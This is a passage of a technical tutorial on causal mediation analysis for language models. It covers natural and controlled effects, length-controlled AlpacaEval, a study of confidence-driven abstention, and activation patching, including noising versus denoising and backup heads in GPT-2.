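- E[Y(1, M(1))] = 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.48
- E[Y(1, M(0))] = 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.28
- E[Y(0, M(1))] = 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.17

| Effect | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 0.48 − 0.12 | 0.36 |
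| Natural direct effect | 0.28 − 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Natural indirect effect | 0.17 − 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Total indirect effect | 0.48 − 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Mediated interaction | 0.20 − 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Controlled direct effect, all responses short | 0.20 − 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Controlled direct effect, all responses long | 0.60 − 0.20 | 0.40 |

Length therefore accounts for 14 percent of the effect by one definition and 56 percent by the other, and two papers could report these figures under the same name. Both are meaningful, but they describe different changes. Making the original model write long responses as often as the retrained one, with nothing else changed, would raise warnings by 5 percentage points. Restoring the original mix of lengths in the retrained model would lower warnings by 20 points.

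The mediated interaction exists because a long response adds 10 percentage points to the warning rate of the original model but 40 to that of the retrained one. This 30-point difference applies to the extra 50 percent of responses that training makes long, so the interaction is 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. A two-part split has to include the interaction in one of the parts. The direct and indirect effects are 0.16 and 0.20 if it is counted as indirect, or 0.31 and 0.05 if it is counted as direct.

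Pearl describes an extreme case in which a drug gives a patient headaches, the patient takes aspirin for them, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. Without the drug, the patient takes no aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing at that level of aspirin. If aspirin alone doesn't help, the natural indirect effect is also zero, even though the drug cures the patient. The controlled direct effect is not zero when everyone is given aspirin.

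Miles calls the difference between the total effect and a controlled direct effect the portion eliminated, meaning the part of the effect that would disappear if someone fixed the mediator. In the example, it is 0.26 if every response is short and −0.04 if every response is long. It isn't an indirect effect, because it can differ from zero even if training has no influence on length. If both models wrote long responses 20 percent of the time, the total effect would be 0.16, and making every response short would still reduce it to 0.10.

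Ordinary adjustment does not recover any of these quantities. With equal numbers of responses from the two models, a linear regression on training and length, without a term for their interaction, gives training a coefficient of about 0.22. This is an average of 0.10 and 0.40, weighted according to how many responses of each kind are in the data. The problem disappears when training and length do not interact, as in the linear equations for mediators, where both kinds of direct effect equal c and both kinds of indirect effect equal ab.

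### What the data must satisfy

The calculation assumed that the observed rates would stay the same if someone set the length. *Sampling weighting strategies in causal mediation analysis* lists the conditions for estimating natural effects from data:

- Consistency: a case that happens to have a certain treatment and mediator value has the same outcome as it would if someone had set them. An instruction to write 400 characters may fail this test if it also makes the model leave out qualifications that it would include in a spontaneous response of 400 characters.
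- Overlap, also called positivity: every kind of case has some chance of each treatment and each mediator value. Without overlap, a regression can only extrapolate.
- Treatment and outcome have no unmeasured common cause.
- Treatment and mediator have no unmeasured common cause.
- Mediator and outcome have no unmeasured common cause.
- Mediator and outcome have no common cause that the treatment itself changes, whether or not anyone has measured it.

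Randomly assigning the treatment rules out confounding between treatment and mediator and between treatment and outcome, but not between mediator and outcome. According to *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, estimating the total effect requires only that treatment and outcome have no unmeasured common cause. Estimating the controlled direct effect requires the same of mediator and outcome as well. Estimating natural effects further requires that treatment and mediator have no unmeasured common cause, and that the treatment doesn't affect any common cause of mediator and outcome.

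When the treatment changes a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, both adjusting for that cause and ignoring it can bias the results. In Han's study of financial warnings, for example, training may have weakened the general tendency to add qualifications. Ignoring this tendency confounds the relationship between length and warnings, but adjusting for it removes part of the effect of fine-tuning. The same problem arises in *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?*, a study of cardiac arrest in which restored circulation is the mediator. Heart rhythm is an obvious covariate, but ambulance crews record it after a bystander has started compressions, which may already have influenced it. The study therefore treats its estimates adjusted for rhythm as a conservative lower bound.

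When all the conditions hold and there are no covariates to adjust for, Pearl's formulas require only observed rates:

Natural direct effect = Σ_m [E(Y | X = 1, m) − E(Y | X = 0, m)] P(m | X = 0)

Natural indirect effect = Σ_m E(Y | X = 0, m) [P(m | X = 1) − P(m | X = 0)]

The natural direct effect is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each mediator value is without treatment. In the example, it is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.16.

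### Comparing two worlds at once

Nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)) in a patient, because it combines the outcome under treatment with the mediator from a world without treatment. To estimate its average, researchers make the cross-world independence assumption, which states that Y(1, m) and M(0) are unrelated among cases with the same covariates. A common cause of the mediator and the outcome generally violates this assumption if the treatment changes it. Ruling out such a cause, which some authors treat as equivalent to the assumption, is enough only if the unexplained variation in the mediator is also unrelated to the unexplained variation in the outcome across the two worlds.

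In the worked example, the original model writes long responses to 20 percent of prompts. To calculate E[Y(1, M(0))], we need to know how often the retrained model would give a warning on those prompts if its responses were long. The table only gives the rate for all prompts, which is 0.60. The natural direct effect is 0.16 if we assume independence, but without that assumption it could be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.28 with the same table, depending on which prompts produce the warnings.

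Miles, summarizing work by Robins and Richardson, explains why an experiment can't settle whether the independence assumption holds. Randomizing the mediator would guarantee independence, but researchers could then no longer see how the treatment affects the mediator. No data can show that the assumption is false, either. *Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points* notes that critics have questioned the policy relevance of natural effects for this reason. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) asks for an account of how someone could carry out the intervention in practice.

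Pearl's defense is that some practical decisions concern a path, not a fixed value of the mediator. Suppose the drug's manufacturer finds a way to eliminate the headaches. Patients will still take different amounts of aspirin for other reasons, so to predict whether the new version will work, the manufacturer needs the natural direct effect rather than the drug's effect at one fixed dose of aspirin. A developer faces the same kind of question when trying to prevent formal text from lengthening responses while keeping its other effects.

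That seems a good reason to want natural effects, though it doesn't make the assumption easier to check. The objection is weaker for language models than for patients. Researchers can give the same prompt to both copies of a model and measure the length of each response. They can also compute nested outcomes inside a network by combining activations from two runs.

Researchers can instead estimate different quantities, called interventional effects, which replace M(0) with a random draw from the distribution of M(0) among cases with the same covariates. In the example, the retrained model would write a long response with probability 0.2 on every prompt, regardless of what the original model would have done. This removes the need for cross-world independence. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) shows that the estimation formulas stay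 the same. The direct effect is therefore still 0.16, but it now describes an experiment that someone could run. Researchers can also estimate interventional effects when the treatment changes a common cause of the mediator and outcome, provided they have measured that cause.

Interventional effects have two drawbacks. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) explains that the direct and indirect parts add up to the effect of changing the treatment and drawing the mediator at random, which may differ from the ordinary total effect. Miles proves that an interventional indirect effect can be nonzero even when the treatment affects no individual case through the mediator.

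For example, suppose half of the prompts ask for poems and half ask about investments. Training makes every poem long instead of short, but length has no influence on warnings in poems. Responses about investments are short with or without training, but they would contain a warning if they were long. No response gains a warning because training made it longer. But if nobody recorded the type of prompt, the random draw would make half of the investment responses long, and the interventional indirect effect would be 0.25.

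### Length-Controlled AlpacaEval

A controlled direct effect is attractive for benchmarks because it avoids cross-world assumptions. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions, and a version of GPT-4 Turbo judges each response against one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its response. Because the judge favors long responses, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the win rate would be if the two responses were equally long.

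They fitted this regression to the judge's preferences:

P(win) = logistic(θ_m − θ_b + φ tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) γ_x)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The θ terms represent the overall quality of the evaluated model m and the baseline b. ΔL is the difference in response length and s is its standard deviation, while tanh makes each additional character count for less as the difference grows. The last term allows for instruction x being harder for one model than for the other. Dubois and colleagues calculate the adjusted win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over the instructions. If a model were as good as the baseline but its responses were always longer by s, and φ were 1, its raw win rate would be 68 percent and its adjusted win rate would be 50 percent.

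Dubois and colleagues sometimes call length a confounder and sometimes an undesirable mediator. It is a mediator, since the choice of model affects response length and not the other way around. They say the controlled direct effect inspired their method, which holds the difference in length at zero. The same quantity is a natural direct effect if the mediator is length itself, because a difference of zero gives each response the length that the baseline's response would have had.

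Their main test was to instruct models to be concise or detailed. The baseline model's raw win rate against its own standard responses was 22.9 percent when it was told to be concise and 64.3 percent when it was told to be detailed. Adjustment narrowed this range to between 41.9 and 51.6 percent. Across 38 models, it also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short responses, rose 20 places after adjustment.

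The smaller range shows that the score became harder to raise by padding, but not that the adjustment isolated the direct effect. If a concise response leaves out useful content, as it may, its win rate should fall below 50 percent even with perfect control for length. The higher correlation makes the score more useful for predicting human votes, but people may also favor long responses, so agreement with them doesn't test whether the score is free of length bias.

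Length and winning can also have a common cause, such as the model's knowledge of an instruction's subject. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated an extreme version by cutting GPT-4's responses to a few characters unless they were much better than the baseline's and similar in length. The regression attributed the losses to shortness, so it predicted a win rate of 25.9 percent at equal length, compared with a raw rate of 3.7 percent. Penalizing large values of φ reduced the predicted rate to 12.2 percent, which is still more than three times the raw rate.

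D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that AlpacaEval doesn't check for overlap, meaning whether a model writes both longer and shorter responses than the baseline. If every response is longer, nobody can tell from the data how good the model's responses would be at the baseline's length. After fine-tuning, one of their models wrote 1,883 more characters on average, and its adjusted win rate rose by 6.99 points. That gain seemed too large to them given the model's results on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known correct answers.

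They did not test whether lack of overlap was the cause. Two of their other fine-tuned models added over 6,000 and 12,000 characters, and those models' adjusted win rates fell, so extrapolation doesn't always favor verbose models. But the objection is correct in principle, and they sensibly propose instructing the models to write shorter or longer responses when overlap is missing.

AlpacaEval's judge and baseline are from November 2023 and long out of date, but researchers still control for length. Two examples from 2026 are the clinical reasoning benchmark and Kirk and colleagues' study of human preferences. The clinical benchmark's verbosity conditions are close to what D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggested.

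### Confidence and abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), the mediator is a model's confidence and the outcome is whether the model declines to answer. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions adapted from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions.

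In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four answers. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the probability each model gave to its choice and rescaled these probabilities to match how often the model was right. In the second phase, the models could also choose a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1 percent, up from 63.7 percent when it had to answer everything.

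The researchers then predicted abstention from confidence in the first phase and from the difficulty of the question. Their difficulty score is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that answered the question correctly, so a higher score means an easier question. On its own, it predicted abstention in every model. When they added confidence for GPT-4o, difficulty became marginal (p = 0.053). The coefficients for the other three models were:

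| Model | Difficulty score alone | Difficulty score with confidence included | p-value with confidence included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.22 | −0.84 | < 0.001 |
| DeepSeek 671B | −1.06 | −0.48 | 0.097 |
| Qwen 80B | −0.76 | +0.04 | 0.86 |

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that confidence, not difficulty, drives abstention. This is plausible for three of the four models as a claim about direct effects. But difficulty can still matter indirectly, because a hard question presumably makes a model less confident, and low confidence makes it abstain. Confidence is then a mediator, which would explain why difficulty's coefficient drops when confidence is controlled for. We should still expect Qwen to abstain more often on harder questions.

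The same regression is more appropriate for estimating the effect of confidence. Difficulty could influence both confidence and abstention, so it makes sense to adjust for it as a confounder. The coefficients of confidence and difficulty therefore need different interpretations. The difficulty score is also a rough measure for models other than GPT-4o. GPT-4o's score correlates at only 0.44 with a score based on Gemma's own runs, and the coefficient of a noisy difficulty measure will tend to shrink when the regression also includes a precise measure of confidence.

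To get causal evidence, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma's activations. Using questions Gemma had answered correctly, they subtracted its average activations in 25 low-confidence cases from those in 25 high-confidence cases. They then added the resulting direction to its activations at various strengths while it responded to 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5 percent of questions when steered most strongly toward low confidence and 7.0 percent when steered most strongly toward high confidence. Because the researchers chose the direction and strength of steering, confounding cannot explain this large effect.

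They then divided the effect, measured in log-odds per unit of steering, into three parts. The part that passes through a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers was −0.55. The part that passes through a "policy shift", a change in how often Gemma abstains at a given level of confidence, was −0.22. The direct effect was −0.32. The three parts sum to −1.09, but the total effect was −0.82.

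### Why the parts exceed the total

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, models the log-odds. Odds ratios are non-collapsible, which means the odds ratio for a whole population can differ from the odds ratio within every subgroup even without confounding.

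Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and a treatment raises abstention as follows:

| | Untreated | Treated | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 9 |
| Hard questions | 50% | 90% | 40 points | 9 |
| All questions | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 5.4 |

The difference in percentage points is the same in each row. The odds ratio is 9 for each kind of question but 5.4 for all questions together, even though the treated and untreated groups have the same mix of questions. Adding difficulty to a logistic regression would therefore raise the treatment coefficient from 1.7 to 2.2 in log-odds.

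Kumaran and colleagues estimated the total effect from a regression without the mediators and the parts from one that included them. The coefficients from the two regressions are on different scales, so the parts need not add up to the total. The researchers attribute the mismatch to the nonlinear logistic function and maintain that the relative contributions can still be interpreted. But they calculate the 67 percent share for confidence by dividing −0.55 by −0.82, which mixes the two scales. Confidence accounts for 50 percent of the sum of the three parts.

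Most of the excess seems to come from the policy shift rather than from non-collapsibility. When the researchers repeated the analysis with difficulty as a covariate, they reported effects of −0.60 through confidence and −0.30 directly. These sum to −0.90, close to the total effect of −0.84.

An effect can be split exactly even on a nonlinear scale. *Examining the causal mediating role of brain pathology* defines natural effects by averaging the potential outcomes and then transforming the averages. In the example with formal text, the average rates of 0.12, 0.28 and 0.48 correspond to log-odds of −1.99, −0.94 and −0.08. The direct effect is 1.05 and the total indirect effect is 0.86, which add up to the total effect of 1.91. Reporting the parts in percentage points would also have avoided the problem and been easier for most readers to understand.

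### When the mediator already contains the outcome

A more basic problem with the steering analysis is that its mediator isn't separate from its outcome. Gemma's answers came from greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable option, so Gemma abstains exactly when abstaining is more probable than any of the four real answers. The confidence mediator is the change in the gap between the probability of the best real answer and the probability of abstaining, and that same gap determines whether Gemma abstains.

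Before steering, the average probability was 0.37 for the best real answer and 0.25 for abstaining, a gap of 0.12. If steering changes the gap by −0.20 on a question with that gap, the new gap is −0.08 and Gemma abstains. The original gap and the mediator, which is the change in the gap, together determine the answer. Rescaling the probabilities doesn't change the answer, because it preserves their order.

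A causal claim about a mediator requires that someone could, in principle, set the mediator and see how the outcome responds, but setting the gap amounts to setting the answer. Steering can affect a greedy choice only by changing which option is most probable, so its direct effect at a given final gap must be zero. The regression gives a direct effect of −0.32 because it includes the change in the gap but not the starting gap, and the same change can make the model abstain on one question and leave its answer to another unchanged.

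The policy shift has a similar flaw. The researchers calculated it from curves fitted to Gemma's abstention decisions, so it too contains information about the outcome.

The steering experiment still shows that the chosen direction strongly affects abstention, but it is less certain that the direction represents confidence. The researchers selected the two groups of cases by the gap between the values for the best real answer and for abstaining, and the groups differed in both values. The average probability of abstaining was 0.12 in the high-confidence group and 0.27 in the low-confidence group, so the direction may partly represent the choice to abstain.

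Confidence from the first phase is a better candidate mediator, because Kumaran and colleagues measured it before the models could abstain. In a separate run, they also asked each model to rate how likely its answer was to be correct. These ratings were worse than the answer probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but they improved predictions of abstention in all four models. This is good evidence that the probabilities don't capture everything relevant to abstention, though it comes from correlations, not from an intervention on confidence.

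In a final phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0 to 100 percent. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose. When the researchers grouped its responses by threshold and by confidence from the first phase, abstention correlated at 0.63 with the threshold and at −0.69 with confidence. When they instead used confidence measured after the instruction, the correlations were 0.11 and −0.91. An analyst who adjusted for the later measure could easily, and wrongly, conclude that the threshold hardly matters. Kumaran and colleagues recognized that the later measure already reflected the instruction, and they used the earlier one in their statistical models.

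## Direct and indirect effects of components inside a network

Researchers can set a mediator inside a network exactly, but they can set the length of a model's response only roughly, by giving the model an instruction.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates that list through a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs take the current list as input and add their output to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

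*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) treats a network's computation as a causal graph. The prompt is the cause, the output is the effect, and any neuron or attention head between them is a mediator. The graph's arrows are known because the network's code determines which components feed into which.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) popularized this approach with a study of gender bias, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They gave versions of GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" as the next word by the probability of "she". In their example, the probabilities were 3.1 and 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect of changing the word was about 93.

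The natural direct effect was measured by running the model on "The man said that" while holding a neuron at its value from "The nurse said that". The natural indirect effect was measured by running the model on the nurse prompt with that neuron set to its value from the man prompt.

They studied attention heads with longer prompts, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and changed "she" to "he". They measured the probability of "was screaming", which fits the farmer, relative to that of "was caring", which fits the nurse. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them.

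The natural direct and natural indirect effects of the heads added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised the researchers because the network is far from linear. The sum is exact if

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

The no-interaction assumption is that changing a head's activation has the same effect whichever prompt the model is given, so the mediated interaction is zero. Vig and colleagues checked this by plotting one side of the equation against the other for every head and prompt. The fitted line had a slope of 1.04 and explained 78 percent of the variation, so the assumption held well on average, but not for every head on every prompt.

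The effects of neurons did not add up in the same way. In GPT-2 small, the effects of changing neurons separately summed to 4.0, while changing them all at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce one another, but their measure probably exaggerates this. If two neurons each multiply the ratio by 10, each has an effect of 9, but together they multiply it by 100, which is an effect of 99.

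Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, avoided the no-interaction assumption. They used the total indirect effect instead of the natural indirect effect and measured everything in log-odds.

### Activation patching in both directions

Researchers now usually call this technique activation patching. It replaces a component's activation in one run of the network with its activation from a run on another input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs:

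1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower prompt.

If the output moves toward "Paris", the replaced activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

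Researchers call the prompt that produces the behavior of interest the clean prompt and the altered one the corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions. Denoising inserts a clean activation into a corrupted run and tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior. Noising inserts a corrupted activation into a clean run and tests whether the clean activation was necessary. If the clean prompt counts as the treatment, the two directions give different indirect effects:

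| | Patched run | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | Clean prompt, corrupted activation | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | Total indirect effect |
| Denoising | Corrupted prompt, clean activation | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | Natural indirect effect |

Two ordinary runs and two patched runs are enough to calculate the effects of both noising and denoising, but many papers report only one. *HydraHead* (2026) describes noising, while *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses denoising and calls the result the "causal indirect effect".

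Noising computes Y(1, M(0)) by saving M(0) from the corrupted run and inserting it into the clean one. Nobody can observe this quantity in a patient, but Vig and colleagues point out that they could calculate a model's output under any intervention on the same sentence. The computed value is exact for each pair of prompts and doesn't require assuming cross-world independence or anything about hidden common causes.

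The combined state is still artificial, and the network may never reach it on a real prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this less of a problem for patching than for ablation, which replaces an activation with zero or an average, because a patched activation comes from a similar prompt.

Interpretability papers also use "direct effect" to mean a component's influence on the output apart from its influence on later components. Ordinary patching mixes the two influences, because everything downstream of the patch responds to it. Path patching separates them by changing what one chosen later component receives and leaving the other routes unchanged. This can show whether a head affects the output only through a second head, or directly while the second head strengthens or weakens the signal.

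### The recanting witness

Skip connections carry the residual stream past each layer's heads and MLP, whose outputs are added to the stream instead of replacing it. Whatever the earlier layers computed from the prompt can therefore reach the model's output both through a head and around it.

Causal researchers call a variable a recanting witness when it lies both on the path being isolated and on another path to the outcome. To isolate the path through the head, the head must receive what the earlier layers computed from the clean prompt, while everything else receives what they computed from the corrupted one. An ordinary experiment on people cannot create this split, so it cannot isolate the path, but denoising creates it in a network.

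The path still doesn't have a single effect, because the result depends on what travels around the head. Noising leaves clean information there, while denoising leaves corrupted information. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the difference between the two results is the mediated interaction:

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0, M(0))

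Like Miles, they use "natural indirect effect" for the total indirect effect, which noising gives. They call the denoising result the "pure indirect effect".

A small example shows where the interaction comes from. Suppose a head and the route around it each contribute 1 to a running total z on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. Later layers turn z into the output.

| How later layers use z | Noising | Denoising | Mediated interaction |
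|---|---|---|---|
| Output is z/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Output rises with z up to 1, then stays flat | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Output is 0 until z reaches 1, then rises | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Either contribution is enough to produce the full output in the second row, while both are needed in the third. Heimersheim and Nanda call these cases OR and AND gates, and warn that noising misses the parts of an OR gate and denoising misses those of an AND gate.

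Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

|mediated interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × maximum curvature

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in the signal that bypasses it. Curvature measures how nonlinearly the rest of the network responds between the clean and corrupted states. The interaction is zero if the prompt change doesn't affect the component, if it doesn't affect the signal that bypasses it, or if the rest of the network responds linearly. When the researchers gradually moved the activations of six heads from their clean to their corrupted values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

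The rest of the network includes the step that converts the model's internal scores for words, called logits, into probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the same change in a word's logit can raise its probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. An interaction measured in probabilities may therefore come partly from this conversion. They generally prefer to measure the difference between two words' logits.

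### Rankings that depend on the direction

Researchers often use patching to rank components and then study the highest-ranked ones, so Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested whether noising and denoising give the same ranking. One of their tasks comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. The outcome is the correct name's logit minus the other name's logit. In another task, the model reads that an event lasted from, say, 1741 to a year beginning with 17, and has to choose last two digits above 41.

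The table gives the rank correlation between the two sets of scores across all heads.

| Task | Corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The two names change places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | From Vig and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Later year | The first year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
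| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year | The first year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

At a correlation of 0.10, a head's rank under noising barely predicts its rank under denoising. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the high correlations to similar prompts, which keep both distances in the bound small. This is plausible, but similar wording can't be the full explanation, since the later-year prompts differ only in one number.

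Symmetry may also contribute to the high correlations. If the two prompts mirror each other, either can serve as the clean one. Exchanging their roles reverses the sign of the interaction, so it averages to zero over a balanced set of prompts, even if it is large for each pair. Swapped names and singular–plural pairs can form such a set, but prompts with three unrelated names cannot. The high correlations are therefore weaker evidence that interactions are small on individual prompts.

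Four heads in GPT-2 small show how far the scores can differ on the indirect-object task when the corrupted prompts contain three unrelated names. Ranks among the model's 144 heads are in parentheses.

| Head | Role in the task | Denoising | Noising | Mediated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Copies the correct name to the output | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Copies the correct name to the output | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
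| Layer 5, head 5 | Helps locate the repeated name | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | Turns attention away from the repeated name | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |

Someone who used only noising would conclude that head 6 in layer 9 makes the model worse at the task, and someone who used only denoising would dismiss the heads in layers 5 and 8. Those two heads help the model choose between Mary and John, but the corrupted prompts contain neither name, so restoring the heads' activations there has almost no effect.

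Scores for single heads also do not predict the effect of patching many at once. Wang and colleagues had identified 26 heads as the circuit for this task, the set of components responsible for the behavior. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched corrupted activations into those 26 heads, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but when they patched all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads pushed the output toward the correct name when the circuit was intact but toward the wrong name when it was patched.

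Some tests of patching methods would not reveal these problems because they use models built with Tracr, which compiles written algorithms into transformers. The interaction was practically zero in 99 of 129 such models. A method that succeeds on them may still misrank components in a trained network.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend measuring the interaction instead of trying to remove it. Anyone who already patches in one direction needs only one more patched run per component to do this, and the measurement shows whether a ranking depends on the choice of direction.

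### Backup heads

An effect can also vanish inside a network because other components compensate. Wang and colleagues found three attention heads that copy the correct name, which they called "name mover heads". When they knocked out all three by replacing their activations with averages from prompts with unrelated names, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads had started to copy the name. They called the eight with the largest effect "backup name mover heads".

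We can think of the knockout as the treatment and the backup heads as a mediator. Knocking out the name movers directly lowers the logit difference, but it also makes the backup heads more active, which raises the logit difference again. The total effect is small because the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs and largely cancel. A name mover can therefore be important in the intact model and still have a knockout effect near zero.

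Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this account in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers changed the logit difference by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backup heads they had identified at their outputs from the intact model, the logit difference fell sharply. That comparison estimates the natural direct effect of the removal. Holding the mediator fixed exposed a real effect here, unlike in the case of Han's financial warnings, where adjusting for a mediator hid one.

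Backup heads are hard to find in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activations and derivatives, and no effect when removed, so no score based on those measurements can distinguish them. Their method therefore measures how much the effect of removing each head grows after the name movers are removed. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. But the researcher must already know which main heads to remove.

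The mediated interaction is not a reliable sign of a backup either. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found negative interactions for the four backups that most resemble name movers, as expected if they were redundant. But three of the four had nearly the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. A head with an interaction of only −0.07 did behave like a backup, with a noising effect that rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were disabled. The score for a single head measures its interaction with everything else, so it doesn't show which other component is involved.

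*HydraHead* describes a head as dispensable if noising it barely changes the output. That is reasonable for a developer who wants to remove only that head. But the head may still do something in the intact model, and removing several such heads together may not be safe.

Wang and colleagues guessed that compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that later layers compensated for a removed attention layer even in models trained without dropout. Compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite that study as finding about 70 percent compensation, which would leave 30 percent of the original effect visible. The 5 percent drop in the indirect-object task therefore reflects unusually complete compensation.

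Layers can also counteract one another in an intact network. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. Patching a layer in such a model therefore measures its effect after the next layer has responded, and that effect may be much smaller than what the layer added.

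They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, the source of most of the evidence on backup heads, so results from GPT-2 may not reliably indicate how newer models compensate. But Gong and colleagues got better-than-random results when they used their method to complete circuits in eight other models, which suggests that backups are not unique to GPT-2.

### What the choice of prompts leaves out

Patching can detect only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that distinguish the two people but misses those that determine that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing for both prompts.

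The choice of corrupted prompt can remove an important head from the results. In the indirect-object task, noising ranks head 5 in layer 5 second when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names. When the names only change places, the head drops out of the top 26. Effects also vary between prompts of the same kind. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs was larger than the average effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs, so the averages are precise, but they can still be a poor guide to what a head does on a particular prompt.

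Patching activations between two prompts in one model also does not show how fine-tuning changed the model's behavior. The treatment in such an experiment is the change of prompt, while the training data and weights stay the same.

Suppose a head's output differs between a question about a risky investment and one about a safe investment, and patching that output strongly affects whether the model gives a warning. If fine-tuning doesn't change what the head does, the head explains none of the resulting drop in warnings. Another head might account for the whole drop yet score zero in the patching experiment, because fine-tuning changed its output equally for both questions.

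Running the same patching experiment on both checkpoints would show whether a head's role in distinguishing the prompts had changed, but not how much of the drop passes through that head. To measure that, the researcher has to take the activations from the two checkpoints on the same prompt, or intervene on something that fine-tuning changed, such as a direction in the activations.

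## Experiments that separate causal pathways

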